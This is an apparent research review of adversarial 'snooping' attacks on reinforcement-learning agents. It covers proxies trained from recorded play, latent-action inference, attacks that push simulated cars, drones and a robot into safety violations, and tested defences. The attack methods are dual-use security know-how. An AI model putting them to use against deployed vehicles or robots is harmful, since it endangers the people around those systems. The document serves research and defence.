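The victims must be competent before the attack. Mohan and colleagues' PPO agent played lunar landing at close to a random level, and small perturbations sometimes improved its score. That result doesn't show that PPO is robust. The tester should set a minimum score in advance and report how many agents failed to reach it.

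A snooping proxy doesn't use the victim's learning algorithm, so "same algorithm" here refers to the agent whose play the proxy learned from. With two algorithms, three victims each and three proxies per recording, there are 18 proxies and 108 pairs of proxy and victim:

| Proxy learned from | Pairs | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 18 | The actual snooping attack |
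| Another victim with the same algorithm | 36 | Transfer to a separate training run |
| A victim with the other algorithm | 54 | Transfer to a separate run and a different algorithm |

The gap between the second and third rows estimates the effect of the algorithm. The gap between the first and second shows how much the attacker gains by snooping on the same agent it attacks. With five budgets and ten episodes at each, one attack method needs 5,400 episodes, plus those for the noise and white-box attacks on each victim.

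The tester should report results for every proxy-victim pair, because an average can hide one fragile victim or one failed proxy. The uncertainty should reflect the number of victims and proxies, not episodes. Dividing the budget each proxy attack needs by the budget a white-box attack needs to do the same damage shows whether an algorithm produces agents that are harder to imitate or merely harder to disturb.

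Even in this design, each victim learns from its own play, so changing the algorithm still changes the training data. Behzadan and Munir avoided this by training two DQN networks on the same stored experience. PPO can't easily be trained this way because its updates rely on recent play by the current policy. But for a tester choosing between ordinary DQN and PPO agents, the combined effect is the relevant one.

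## What passive observation cannot reveal

Some weaknesses of a snooping attack would remain even with a perfect network and unlimited recordings, because the missing information never reaches the attacker. A recording shows at most the actions the victim chose in the situations its own play led to, and in the S and SR settings it leaves out even those actions. An attacker can fill some of these gaps with assumptions about the game, but needs more access to learn the facts.

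### Actions the victim never takes

In a ball game, a victim might have a state where it can go left or right but always goes left, earning a return of 1. Going right might earn 0 because the victim would miss the ball, or 1 because the ball is still far away. Since the victim never goes right in that state, the recordings are the same in both cases, and an attacker cannot determine from them which is true.

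The timed attack in SRA depends on this missing value. It perturbs an observation only if the softmax of the actions' estimated values is spread widely enough. With a threshold of 0.3, the two possibilities lead to opposite decisions:

| Value of going right | Softmax (left, right) | Spread | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | No |

A trained model will still output a value for going right by extrapolating from other states. This can work well. For example, a Pong victim moves up in some frames and down in others, so an action-conditioned psychic can learn what each button does and apply that to a frame where the victim never pressed it. But the attacker then assumes that the buttons work the same way everywhere, and the assessor may have to value a position the victim has never been in.

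A victim that sometimes explores would give the attacker evidence of what its less usual actions lead to. If it moved right in 2% of 1,000 similar states, the recordings would contain about 20 examples of what happens next. At 0.1%, they would contain about one, with a 37% chance of none. Operators have little reason to leave random exploration on after training, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it was off. A PPO victim that samples its actions does try alternatives, but it seldom takes an action it has learned is disastrous. The recordings therefore contain the fewest alternative actions at the critical moments that a timed attack targets.

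An attack that uses an imitator to perturb every step largely avoids this problem, because the imitator predicts the victim's actions and doesn't need to estimate the value of the alternatives.

### Offline learning as a way to a better proxy

An attacker in SRA sees the states, actions and rewards, which is everything a reinforcement learning algorithm needs except the ability to act. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from such recordings alone. In principle, a snooping attacker could use it to train a surrogate agent without access to the game, then use the surrogate's action values to time attacks.

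*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that training on passively observed data would work well. In its experiments, an active double DQN agent played the game while a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order but never chose an action. The passive agent usually played far worse. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent normally took, but agreed less about the others. Across 57 Atari games, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

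Another of their experiments is closer to snooping. They froze a trained agent, made an exact copy and continued training the copy on the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they trained it by plain regression on the returns that followed each action. An assessor learns the same way, except that it values states instead of actions. The copy predicted values well for typical actions but poorly for rare ones. Their four main test games were the same ones Inkawhich and colleagues used.

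The passive agent did substantially better when the active agent explored more. "Sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action, made little difference, so randomness in the environment evidently does not replace exploration by the victim.

Many offline methods guard against such errors by staying close to the recorded actions or by assigning low values to the rest. This caution could mislead an attacker who is choosing when to strike. In the two-action example, a pessimistic method might value going right at 0, whatever its true value. It would also assign low values to the unrecorded actions wherever the victim always makes the same choice. The attacker would then strike almost constantly, and the timing rule would measure how predictable the victim is.

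Recordings of the victim's training would be more useful, because they include play by earlier and worse versions of the policy. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that an earlier study succeeded at offline learning on Atari because it used all 200 million steps of a training run, while their passive agents used the most recent million. An attacker who recorded training would therefore learn more about the actions the final policy no longer takes, but would have worse data for an assessor of that policy.

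An offline agent may still make a good proxy even if its play collapses. In the robot experiments of Kalra and colleagues, a policy that never completed a task still supplied damaging perturbations. Nobody seems to have tested an offline agent as a snooping proxy on Atari, though the experiment would take little work for anyone who already has SRA recordings.

### States that the attack itself creates

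A successful attack drives the victim into situations that it avoids in normal play, so the proxy has little or no data on them. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was why their attacks weakened over time. They argue that an attack can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of how the victim recovers from mistakes. An attacker who only watches the victim will see few recoveries if the victim rarely makes mistakes.

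Imitation learning has a well-studied version of this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed an imitator that takes over from the expert it copied. Suppose that each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and that the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

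The T² appears because one early mistake can spoil every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the reasoning. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an imitator that never recovers loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the expected loss is about 48 steps, within the bound of 100. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps.

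Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They also give a milder bound, uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a game where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small.

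Imitation errors also do not always compound as badly as the first bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained with the same cross-entropy loss as the snooping imitator. For a deterministic expert that follows one fixed rule at every step, as a frozen DQN victim does, they prove a bound on lost reward that grows only linearly with T. The proof assumes that the imitator's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. That may not hold for the Atari imitators, whose networks were smaller than those of the DQN victims. For experts that choose actions at random, as a PPO victim can, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable.

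None of these bounds applies directly to a snooping attack, because the imitator only supplies gradients and the victim still chooses the actions. The feedback may even run in the opposite direction, since an imitator in control tends to make more mistakes after its first, whereas a proxy whose attack succeeds may become less effective and let the victim recover. Suppose the attack pushes the victim out of familiar states on 10% of the steps it spends in them. If the perturbations still work in unfamiliar states and the victim returns on only 5% of steps there, it spends 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%, of its time in unfamiliar states. If they stop working there and it returns on 20% of steps, that share falls to 33%.

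The victim may also play badly in unfamiliar states even without interference from the attacker, which would hide a weakening proxy. Zhao and colleagues' model reads past actions as well as frames, and once the attack begins, those past actions include some the victim would not normally have taken. This could be a second cause of the weakening they saw.

To check for loss of coverage, a tester can save the clean version of each observation during the attacked run, give it to the victim afterwards, and compare the victim's choice with the imitator's prediction. If the imitator's accuracy was 97% on held-out recordings and falls to 70% after a few hundred attacked steps, the run has reached states that the imitator's training data doesn't cover. If accuracy stays high while the attack weakens, the cause is something other than coverage.

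### When the screen gives a hidden action away

In S and SR, the attacker has to infer actions from their effects. Sometimes this is easy, as when a paddle moves up between two frames. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, sets out why it can't always work. For one victim, the recordings reveal only the left side of

p(o′ | o) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) π(a | o)

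where o and o′ are successive observations, π is the victim's policy and the other factor describes what each action does. Schur proves that different combinations of policy and effects can give the same left side. His example is a video of a television that changes channel. Someone may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken.

The same ambiguity arises when a paddle moves up in 70% of similar frames. The victim may choose "up" 70% of the time with controls that always work, or it may always choose "up" with controls that fail 30% of the time. An attacker who knows from a source other than the recordings that Atari controls are reliable can rule out the second explanation.

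Recordings of several victims can resolve the ambiguity if the victims' policies differ, but recordings of identical frozen agents would not help. If two agents share an environment and one moves its paddle up more often than the other, the difference must come from their choices. Schur proves that an observer can recover the actions and their effects, though not the actions' names, from enough sufficiently different policies, at least as many as there are actions. The proof assumes that the number of actions is known and that an agent's identity affects the next observation only through its action.

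An attacker who only observes the victim cannot tell apart actions that have the same effect, but this hardly matters for the attack. If two buttons both move the paddle up, making the victim press one instead of the other does no damage.

#### Latent actions as attack labels

Researchers who want to train robots and game players from unlabelled video have built practical methods for inferring actions. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) introduced one called LAPO. Adapted to an attack in S, it would work like this:

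1. An inverse model looks at two successive frames and outputs a latent action, a small code for whatever changed between them.
2. A forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The two models train together, and the code has to be small enough that it can't simply carry the whole second frame.
3. The attacker labels every recorded frame with its code and trains an imitator to predict the code from the first frame alone.
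4. The attacker computes perturbations from this imitator, just as in SA.

The first three steps come from LAPO, whose latent actions closely matched the real ones in a video game. The attacker wouldn't need the actions' names, because pushing the victim away from "code 3" works just as well as pushing it away from "up". But each code must mean the same thing throughout the game. If code 3 means "up" in one part of the screen and "down" in another, the imitator's predicted code can change even when the action doesn't, and the attacker may waste its perturbations on causing that change.

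This proxy could suit S better than the psychic because its attack would target the victim's choice of action rather than the brightness of a predicted frame. No published attack appears to have used latent actions this way. The closest is the no-box attack by Yamabe and colleagues, but its training involves running the victim.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, points out that if the victim always makes the same choice in a given state, an unrestricted forward model can predict the next frame without using the code. The inverse model could then output the same code every time. Lachapelle proves that the codes match the real actions under several conditions, including that each action always has a distinct effect and that the forward model's prediction changes continuously with the frame. Real networks can approximate an abrupt switch closely enough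 to weaken the safeguard that continuity provides. A deterministic victim in a predictable game may therefore be a hard case for latent actions, even though it is the best case for a psychic. A tester can check for this problem by giving the forward model random codes. If its error doesn't rise, the codes carry no information.

Other moving objects, called distractors, also make it harder to infer an agent's actions from video. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) explains that without distractors, latent actions tend to match the real ones because the real actions best predict what changes. If background movement is correlated with the agent's actions, finding the part of the scene that the agent controls can take exponentially more data from video alone than from recordings that include the actions. The opponent's paddle in Pong might be such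 a distractor, since both paddles follow the ball.

A brief leak of real actions could help an attacker a great deal. Schur cites earlier work that used a small amount of labelled gameplay to train an inverse model, which then labelled a large collection of videos. An attacker who decrypted a vehicle's commands for ten minutes could do the same with months of camera footage. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) goes further by improving a policy offline in the space of latent actions, and it uses scarce labels only to translate those actions into physical ones. Brief gaps in the protection of the command channel may therefore greatly reduce security.

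### No rehearsal

A strict snooping attacker can't see how the victim responds to a perturbation until the attack has begun, and by definition it can't use what it sees then. This makes the perturbation budget hard to choose, because the right size depends on how fragile the victim is and how well the proxy's gradient matches the victim's, and the attacker can measure neither. It can find the budget that changes the action of a proxy trained to imitate the victim, but changing the victim's own action may take a budget several times larger.

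If nobody is checking the observations, the attacker can make the largest change it is capable of. The size of the change matters when a larger one is more likely to raise an alarm.

Even an attacker who watches the victim's actions during the attack cannot easily confirm that it worked. The attacker never sees what the victim would have done on the clean frame and has to rely on the imitator's prediction instead. Suppose the imitator is wrong on 3% of frames and the perturbations change 2% of the victim's actions. If the two are independent, the victim's action will differ from the prediction on about 5% of frames, and about 60% of those differences will be the imitator's errors. The attacker could hardly tell a weak attack from a useless one on any single frame, but could detect the rise from 3% to 5% over a long run.

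Fan and colleagues work under a similar restriction. Their attacker searches for a good perturbation at every step, but it evaluates each candidate using only its own models, without any output from the victim. A longer search can therefore improve the perturbation only to the extent that those models are accurate.

*SEBA* gives an idea of how much practising on the victim can help an attacker. Its attacker shows the victim perturbed frames, records the resulting actions and rewards, and trains a critic to predict the victim's return under attack. A second network learns to produce perturbations that lower this prediction. The two networks take turns training over 20 rounds, with 5,000 steps each per round. After that, the attack runs without further queries. On a simulated running task, it cut the victim's score to 1.6, while an iterative attack that used the victim's gradients left it at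 151 with the same perturbation budget of 8/255. By practising, the attacker learned which mistakes reduce the victim's return, information that the victim's gradient doesn't provide. *SEBA* also reports steering chosen parts of the victim's action, such as a single joint, toward a target. A strict attacker can also aim for a particular action but can't practise, and if the victim rarely takes that action, the proxy has hardly any examples of what leads to it.

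### Which extra access removes which limit

Only some of these limits are proved, and different kinds of access remove them:

| What the attacker lacks | Basis for the limit | Access that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an action the victim never takes | Proved by the two-action example | A copy of the environment, or queries that return action values |
| The victim's behaviour in states the attack creates | Attacks weakened in experiments, but the cause is untested | Queries in those states |
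| The victim's hidden actions | Proved for one victim, without further assumptions | The action signal, or recordings of several different victims |
| The victim's response to a given perturbation | Follows from the ban on queries | Queries |

With a copy of the environment, the attacker can try actions the victim didn't take and see what happens, using an imitator to choose the victim's later actions. But the copy doesn't show how the real victim would react to a perturbed frame. The attacker may need to generate only a small share of its training data by acting in the copy. When Ostrovski and colleagues let a passive agent generate 10% to 20% of its own training data, its performance improved greatly, and at 50% it matched the active agent.

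Queries reveal how the victim responds to any input the attacker can construct but, unlike passive observation, not what its actions lead to. If the victim returns only its chosen action, the attacker doesn't learn what each action is worth. If it returns a value for every action, as in the imitation attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker learns the victim's estimates, though not the true values. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a passive network to match all of the active network's outputs, which closed most of the performance gap between them, though not in every game. Queries also don't guarantee accurate imitation in unfamiliar states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, an imitator's error grows quadratically with episode length even if it can query the expert freely.

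When a snooping attack fails, a tester who owns the victim can add these kinds of access one at a time. The tester might first retrain the imitator on the victim's choices during the failed attack. If an attack using the retrained imitator does much more damage, the first one failed mainly because the attacker didn't know how the victim behaves under attack. An adaptive attacker could learn this by watching how the victim responds to its attempts.

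## Causing safety violations from recorded behaviour, and the defences tested

An attacker may care more about making a vehicle speed or a drone leave its permitted area than about lowering the victim's score. Fan and colleagues built an attack for this purpose that doesn't query the victim. Their attacker has more access than a strict snooping attacker would. It has 20 recorded episodes of the victim's observations and actions, and a matching environment where it can train its own agent and collect the task's rewards. It doesn't know which states are unsafe.

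The victim agents are trained with safe reinforcement learning, where each step can produce a cost as well as a reward. The cost counts violations of a safety rule, and training maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost under a limit.

### Why lost reward is a poor measure of danger

Breaking a safety rule often increases an agent's reward. For example, a car that ignores the speed limit covers more ground. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy "tempting" if it has a higher return than the best policy that obeys the safety limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no safe policy has a higher return than the best safe one. An attack that pushes a victim's return above that level therefore has to cause violations.

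They tested this with two attacks that use the victim's gradients and its critics, which are learned estimates of future reward and cost. The Max-cost attack steers the victim toward actions with high estimated cost, and the Max-reward attack toward actions with high estimated reward. In CarRun, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries but must stay under a speed limit. At a budget of 0.05, the Max-reward attack raised the car's average cost from 0.16 to 184, but it also raised the average return from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the return would have seen an improvement.

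Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that changes the victim's action probabilities as much as possible. It reduced the return but often failed to increase safety violations, apparently because a badly driven car stays away from the risky places. In CarCircle, where a car circles inside a safe region, it caused fewer violations than random noise. The usual attack using an imitator also doesn't aim for violations, so tests with it may understate the danger to an agent with safety limits.

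### From recordings to a perturbation

Fan and colleagues' attacker trains three models before the attack:

1. A score separates the states in the recordings from the states that the attacker's own agent visits, with higher values for the latter.
2. A surrogate agent learns to earn the task's reward while avoiding states with high scores. The score and the surrogate train in alternation.
3. A dynamics model learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.

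The score serves as a proxy for danger and requires no safety labels. The reward encourages the attacker's agent to drive fast, but the victim never drives fast in the recordings, so the score rises with speed. But any other difference from the recorded behaviour also affects the score. For example, if the victim keeps to the left of a wide road, the score may rise on the right-hand side, even though driving there is safe.

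A theorem in an earlier version of the paper assumes that the score is within ξ of the true cost in every state. It follows immediately that a state scoring above η has a true cost above η − ξ. But the result cited to support the assumption compares the total costs of whole policies, which doesn't guarantee an accurate score in each state.

During the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

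score( f( s, π_L(s + δ) ) )

where π_L is the surrogate and f is the dynamics model. The gradient is a product of three effects: how the observation changes the surrogate's action, how the action changes the next state, and how the next state changes the score.

Suppose the only input is a car's speed. The surrogate reduces the throttle by 0.8 for each extra unit of observed speed, each unit of throttle adds 0.5 to the next speed, and each unit of speed adds 2 to the score. The gradient of the score with respect to observed speed is −0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.8, so the attacker lowers the observed speed to raise the score, and the car accelerates.

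A tester who implements this must give the dynamics model the true state, as the stated objective does. The pseudocode in the earlier version gives it the altered state instead. In the example, if the next speed is the current speed plus the effect of the throttle, that mistake adds 2 to the gradient, changing it from −0.8 to +1.2. The attacker would then raise the observed speed, and the car would brake.

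### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked one victim in each of five tasks, at three budgets per task, and averaged the cost over 50 episodes. Each step with a safety violation adds 1 to the cost.

| Task | Violation | Cost without attack | Cost at the largest budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Driving above 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 1.14 | 124.80 |
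| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.16 | 54.82 |

Episodes last at most 300 steps in every task except MetaDrive, so the CarRun and DroneRun victims broke the rules on at least 85% of steps. The MetaDrive result amounts to about 12 speeding steps in an episode of up to 1,001, though it is very large as a ratio. Collisions and leaving the road end a MetaDrive episode without adding to the cost.

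In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more violations than every baseline with the same access to the victim, though in these simulations those baselines were all random noise. The attack also beat both the Max-cost and Max-reward attacks in 7 conditions, including all three on MetaDrive. An attack without the victim's gradients can't beat the best possible attack that has them, so those two attacks must have fallen well short of the worst case.

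MetaDrive is the clearest case of an attack causing harm with little change in return. The victim's return was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack. On DroneRun, increasing the attack budget raised the safety cost from 8.68 to 256.14 and the return from 829 to 964, though the drone had earned 1,137 without an attack.

Total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. A drone that fails early has fewer steps in which to break a rule, so the total cost fell at the larger budgets. A tester should report the cost per step and the number of early endings alongside the total.

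### Where the attack did worse than noise

The attack lost to noise in three conditions: CarRun at a budget of 0.05, and DroneRun at 0.05 and 0.10. Another experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain the DroneRun failure. They kept the score but replaced the surrogate's gradient with the victim's own. The table compares average costs at a budget of 0.10, over 50 episodes for the surrogate results and 20 for the others.

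| Task | Uniform noise | Score with the surrogate's gradient | Score with the victim's gradient | Scrambled score with the victim's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 | 52.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 49.8 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 14.9 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 | 83.9 |

On DroneRun, attacks based on the score did great damage when they used the victim's gradient, so the score was probably sound and the surrogate was a poor match for the victim. On the other tasks, attacks using the surrogate did 94%, 68% and 55% as much damage beyond noise as those using the victim's gradient. Attacks based on scrambled scores, which were trained on shuffled labels, did much less damage than those based on the real score on every task. This is good evidence that the real score carries useful information about danger.

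A strict snooping attacker couldn't train this score, because training requires states from the attacker's own agent. Fan and colleagues also tried three simpler scores that measure only how far a state lies from the recorded ones. At a budget of 0.10, the best of these reached a cost of 62.6 on CarCircle, 32.3 on CarRun and 17.8 on DroneCircle. This was clearly better than uniform noise on CarCircle, somewhat better on DroneCircle and no better on CarRun.

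With these simpler scores, an attack for SA might need no environment at all. The attacker could train the distance score, the dynamics model and an imitator on the same recordings and multiply their gradients together. Fan and colleagues' test used the surrogate from the main experiments, so it doesn't show how well this fully passive version would work.

### Recordings from a different agent

The attack can also use recordings of an agent other than the victim. Fan and colleagues trained all three models on recordings of one agent and attacked another that had trained independently on the same task. Across 11 pairs of agents and three budgets, the resulting cost was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Even if an operator hides a controller's behaviour perfectly, an attacker may therefore be able to use somebody else's published driving logs.

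The median doesn't show some odd results on CarRun, where attacks trained on the victims' own recordings failed but swapping recordings between two victims worked in both directions. With the swap, the cost at a budget of 0.10 rose from 4.9 to 102.4 for one victim and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. Fan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fix a failed attack by changing recordings. The failures may also have been bad luck in training, which the team could have checked by retraining on the original recordings with new random seeds.

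This experiment also makes the main result look less secure. With the victims' own recordings, the attack beat matched noise in 19 of the 33 conditions (58%), compared with 12 of 15 (80%) in the main results. With the other agent's recordings, it beat noise in 25 of the 33. Some victims may appear in several pairs, so the conditions aren't fully independent, but the advantage over noise clearly varies a lot between victims.

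### A small robot that left its track

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track. An encoder compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, which the victim received along with the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The attacker changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and if the robot drove off the track, the remaining steps counted toward the cost. Counting them avoids the problem on DroneCircle, where failing early made the total look better.

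| Attack | Runs that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, same sessions | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Surrogate, changing the action as much as possible | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Surrogate, changing the action probabilities as much as possible | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Surrogate with the score | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Victim's gradient with the score | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

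The comparison with noise uses only five noise runs, but if noise and the attack were equally harmful, a split this extreme would occur about once in 2,000 times. The two attacks that didn't use the score had the same surrogate and did about half as much damage, so aiming at danger evidently helps even when the gradient comes from an imperfect copy of the victim.

The attacker altered the encoder's output directly, and there may be no real image that the encoder would turn into those numbers. Someone who could only place objects in front of the camera, or alter its pixels, might do far less. The budget of 0.1 may also be too generous for the speed reading. If that reading is in metres per second, 0.1 is 28% of the robot's speed limit of 0.36.

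### Victims trained to resist attack

Liu and colleagues had released victims trained in two ways to resist attacks. In adversarial training, the victim learns while an attack alters its observations. Regularisation instead adds a penalty when the victim's action probabilities differ between a clean observation and an altered one. Fan and colleagues attacked one victim of each kind per task at a budget of 0.10:

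| Victim's training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, Max-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, Max-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, largest change in action probabilities | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, Max-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, Max-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded: return near zero |

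Adversarial and noise training gave inconsistent protection. On CarCircle, they cut the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the attack still produced a cost of at least 65. A tester who used only random noise would have judged these victims safe. Inkawhich and colleagues' noise-trained Atari agents also remained vulnerable to an imitator.

On DroneRun, the attack led to higher costs for the hardened victims than for the ordinary one, possibly because the surrogate could match the hardened victims more easily. The ordinary victim's cost of 65.6 comes from a condition in which the attack did no better than noise, and its cost was 267.1 when the attack used the victim's own gradient. The table therefore doesn't show that adversarial training made the drone more fragile.

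Regularisation lowered the cost on every task, most sharply on CarCircle, where it fell from 96.8 to 0.8. Attacks using that victim's own gradients raised its cost only to 7.5. But regularisation could also reduce the clean return, which fell from 1,137 to 553 on DroneRun.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On CarCircle, adversarially trained victims had an average cost of 1 to 9 under their Max-cost and Max-reward attacks, while regularised victims had 84 to 126. The budget could explain part of the reversal, because 0.10 is two to four times what the released victims were probably trained with. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their cars at 0.05 and their drones at 0.025. The attacks also differ. Because Fan and colleagues' table has only one victim per cell, neither ranking is safe to rely on for a new system.

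### Keeping a distance from the limit

Liu and colleagues prove a bound that shows what regularisation is buying. If an attacker alters a single observation, the expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε ( pC + γC / (1 − γ) )

Here L measures how quickly the victim's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. Halving L halves the bound. A victim with L = 0 would be immune, but only because it would ignore its observations. This may be why strong regularisation can ruin the return.

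The paper also concludes from the formula that a victim should keep its distance from unsafe states, which lowers p. The formula only weakly supports this advice. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, lowering p from 1 to 0 reduces the bound only from 10 to 9.9.

The experimental evidence for keeping a distance is better. Fan and colleagues attacked CarRun victims that had been trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, and happened to drive more slowly. These victims had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used their own gradients. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary victim. Their return was 7% to 15% lower. The change of algorithm may have contributed to these results, so a cleaner test would train one algorithm with several speed limits and attack each version.

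### Contaminating the recordings

The owner of the recordings could corrupt them before release. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. They then retrained the attacker's models and attacked the same victims. On DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, reducing the cost it caused to between 15% and 70% of the original. On CarCircle, the cost ranged from 71% to 125% of the original.

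On DroneRun, contaminated recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. With clean recordings, the attack had been weaker than noise at those budgets, so the contamination may have improved a failed surrogate by accident. Either way, an owner can't rely on contamination for protection.

Contamination also suits only published datasets. It doesn't defend against eavesdropping, because a snooping attacker reads the live observations and commands, and corrupting those would corrupt the victim's own behaviour.

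### Hiding the actions and rewards

Encrypting the actions should help more than encrypting the rewards. An attacker who can't see the rewards can still use an imitator, the strongest proxy in Inkawhich and colleagues' Atari tests. Without the actions, the attacker has to use an assessor or a psychic, which are generally weaker.

However, an attacker with a matching environment can recover encrypted actions from the states, using a method designed for robots that learn by watching (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018, *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*). The attacker acts at random in its own environment, trains an inverse model on the actions it took, and uses that model to label the recordings with actions so that an imitator can learn from them. A strict snooping attacker can't use this method because it can't act in a matching environment.

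Network traffic can also reveal a robot's activity, even when encrypted. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, lists packet size, timing and direction among the possible sources of such leaks. In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) used encrypted traffic to identify which of four tasks a robot arm was performing, with 97% accuracy. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) reports an average accuracy of about 60% in identifying the movements of a remotely operated robot.

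The 97% figure doesn't mean that an attacker could train a good imitator this way. Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker owned the same model of robot and knew the four possible tasks, such as pouring water or pressing a key. Each task lasted 5 to 30 seconds. Training an imitator requires the action at every step, and a controller that chooses 15 actions a second would choose 75 in the shortest task.

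Operators can reduce the leak by making all packets the same length or by sending fixed-size packets at a constant rate, including dummy ones. Tang and colleagues found it hard to do this without making the network less efficient. Their robot can't start its next action until the full command and feedback have arrived, so delays slow it down. A controller that already sends one short command of fixed length at every step would leak less through packet length and timing.

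None of this stops the attacker from altering the observations, and an attacker might still use recordings of some other agent. Authenticating the observation channel, so that the receiver rejects any frame altered in transit, would block an attacker on the network. It wouldn't help against malicious software that alters the image before the sender authenticates it or after the receiver checks it.

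### Randomising near-equal actions

Behzadan and Hsu proposed making the victim harder to imitate by having it choose at random among actions with nearly equal values. If a victim values three actions at 5.00, 4.95 and 1.00 and the tolerated loss is 0.1, it would choose between the first two. They did not test the idea, and the inequality in their printed algorithm is backwards, so it would instead choose between the actions worth 5.00 and 1.00.

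Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, later tested a version in which the victim takes its best action with probability δ and otherwise picks among actions whose values are within ρ of the best. They bound the expected loss over N steps by N(1 − δ)ρ. For 1,000 steps with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, the bound is 10 units of estimated value, but the real loss can differ if the victim's estimates are wrong. In Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders, imitators trained on the randomised play generally scored lower than a control imitator early in training.

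They measured how well the imitators played, not whether perturbations computed on them fooled the victim, so the proposal remains untested as a defence against snooping attacks. It might help a little, judging by the imitator's gradient. If an imitator gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, its attack pushes the victim mainly toward the second action, which is nearly as good as the first. But the victim doesn't randomise when one action is far better than the rest, which is when a wrong action does the most harm.

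Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, trained two policies together so that a copy of their combined behaviour would fail. The operator picks one policy at random for each episode, and an imitator that can't tell which is playing learns a mixture of the two. On a 10 × 10 grid where each step loses a point, the best policy averaged −9 and the pair averaged −15.27, while the copy averaged −45.18 even after training on a million recorded steps. The defence made the operator's own journeys about 70% longer than the best policy's.

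An imitator that performs badly can still produce perturbations that harm the victim, as Kalra and colleagues' robot experiments showed. Testing either defence would therefore mean training one imitator on protected recordings and another on ordinary ones, then comparing how much their perturbations harm the same victim. Random-sign perturbations with the same budget would serve as a control.
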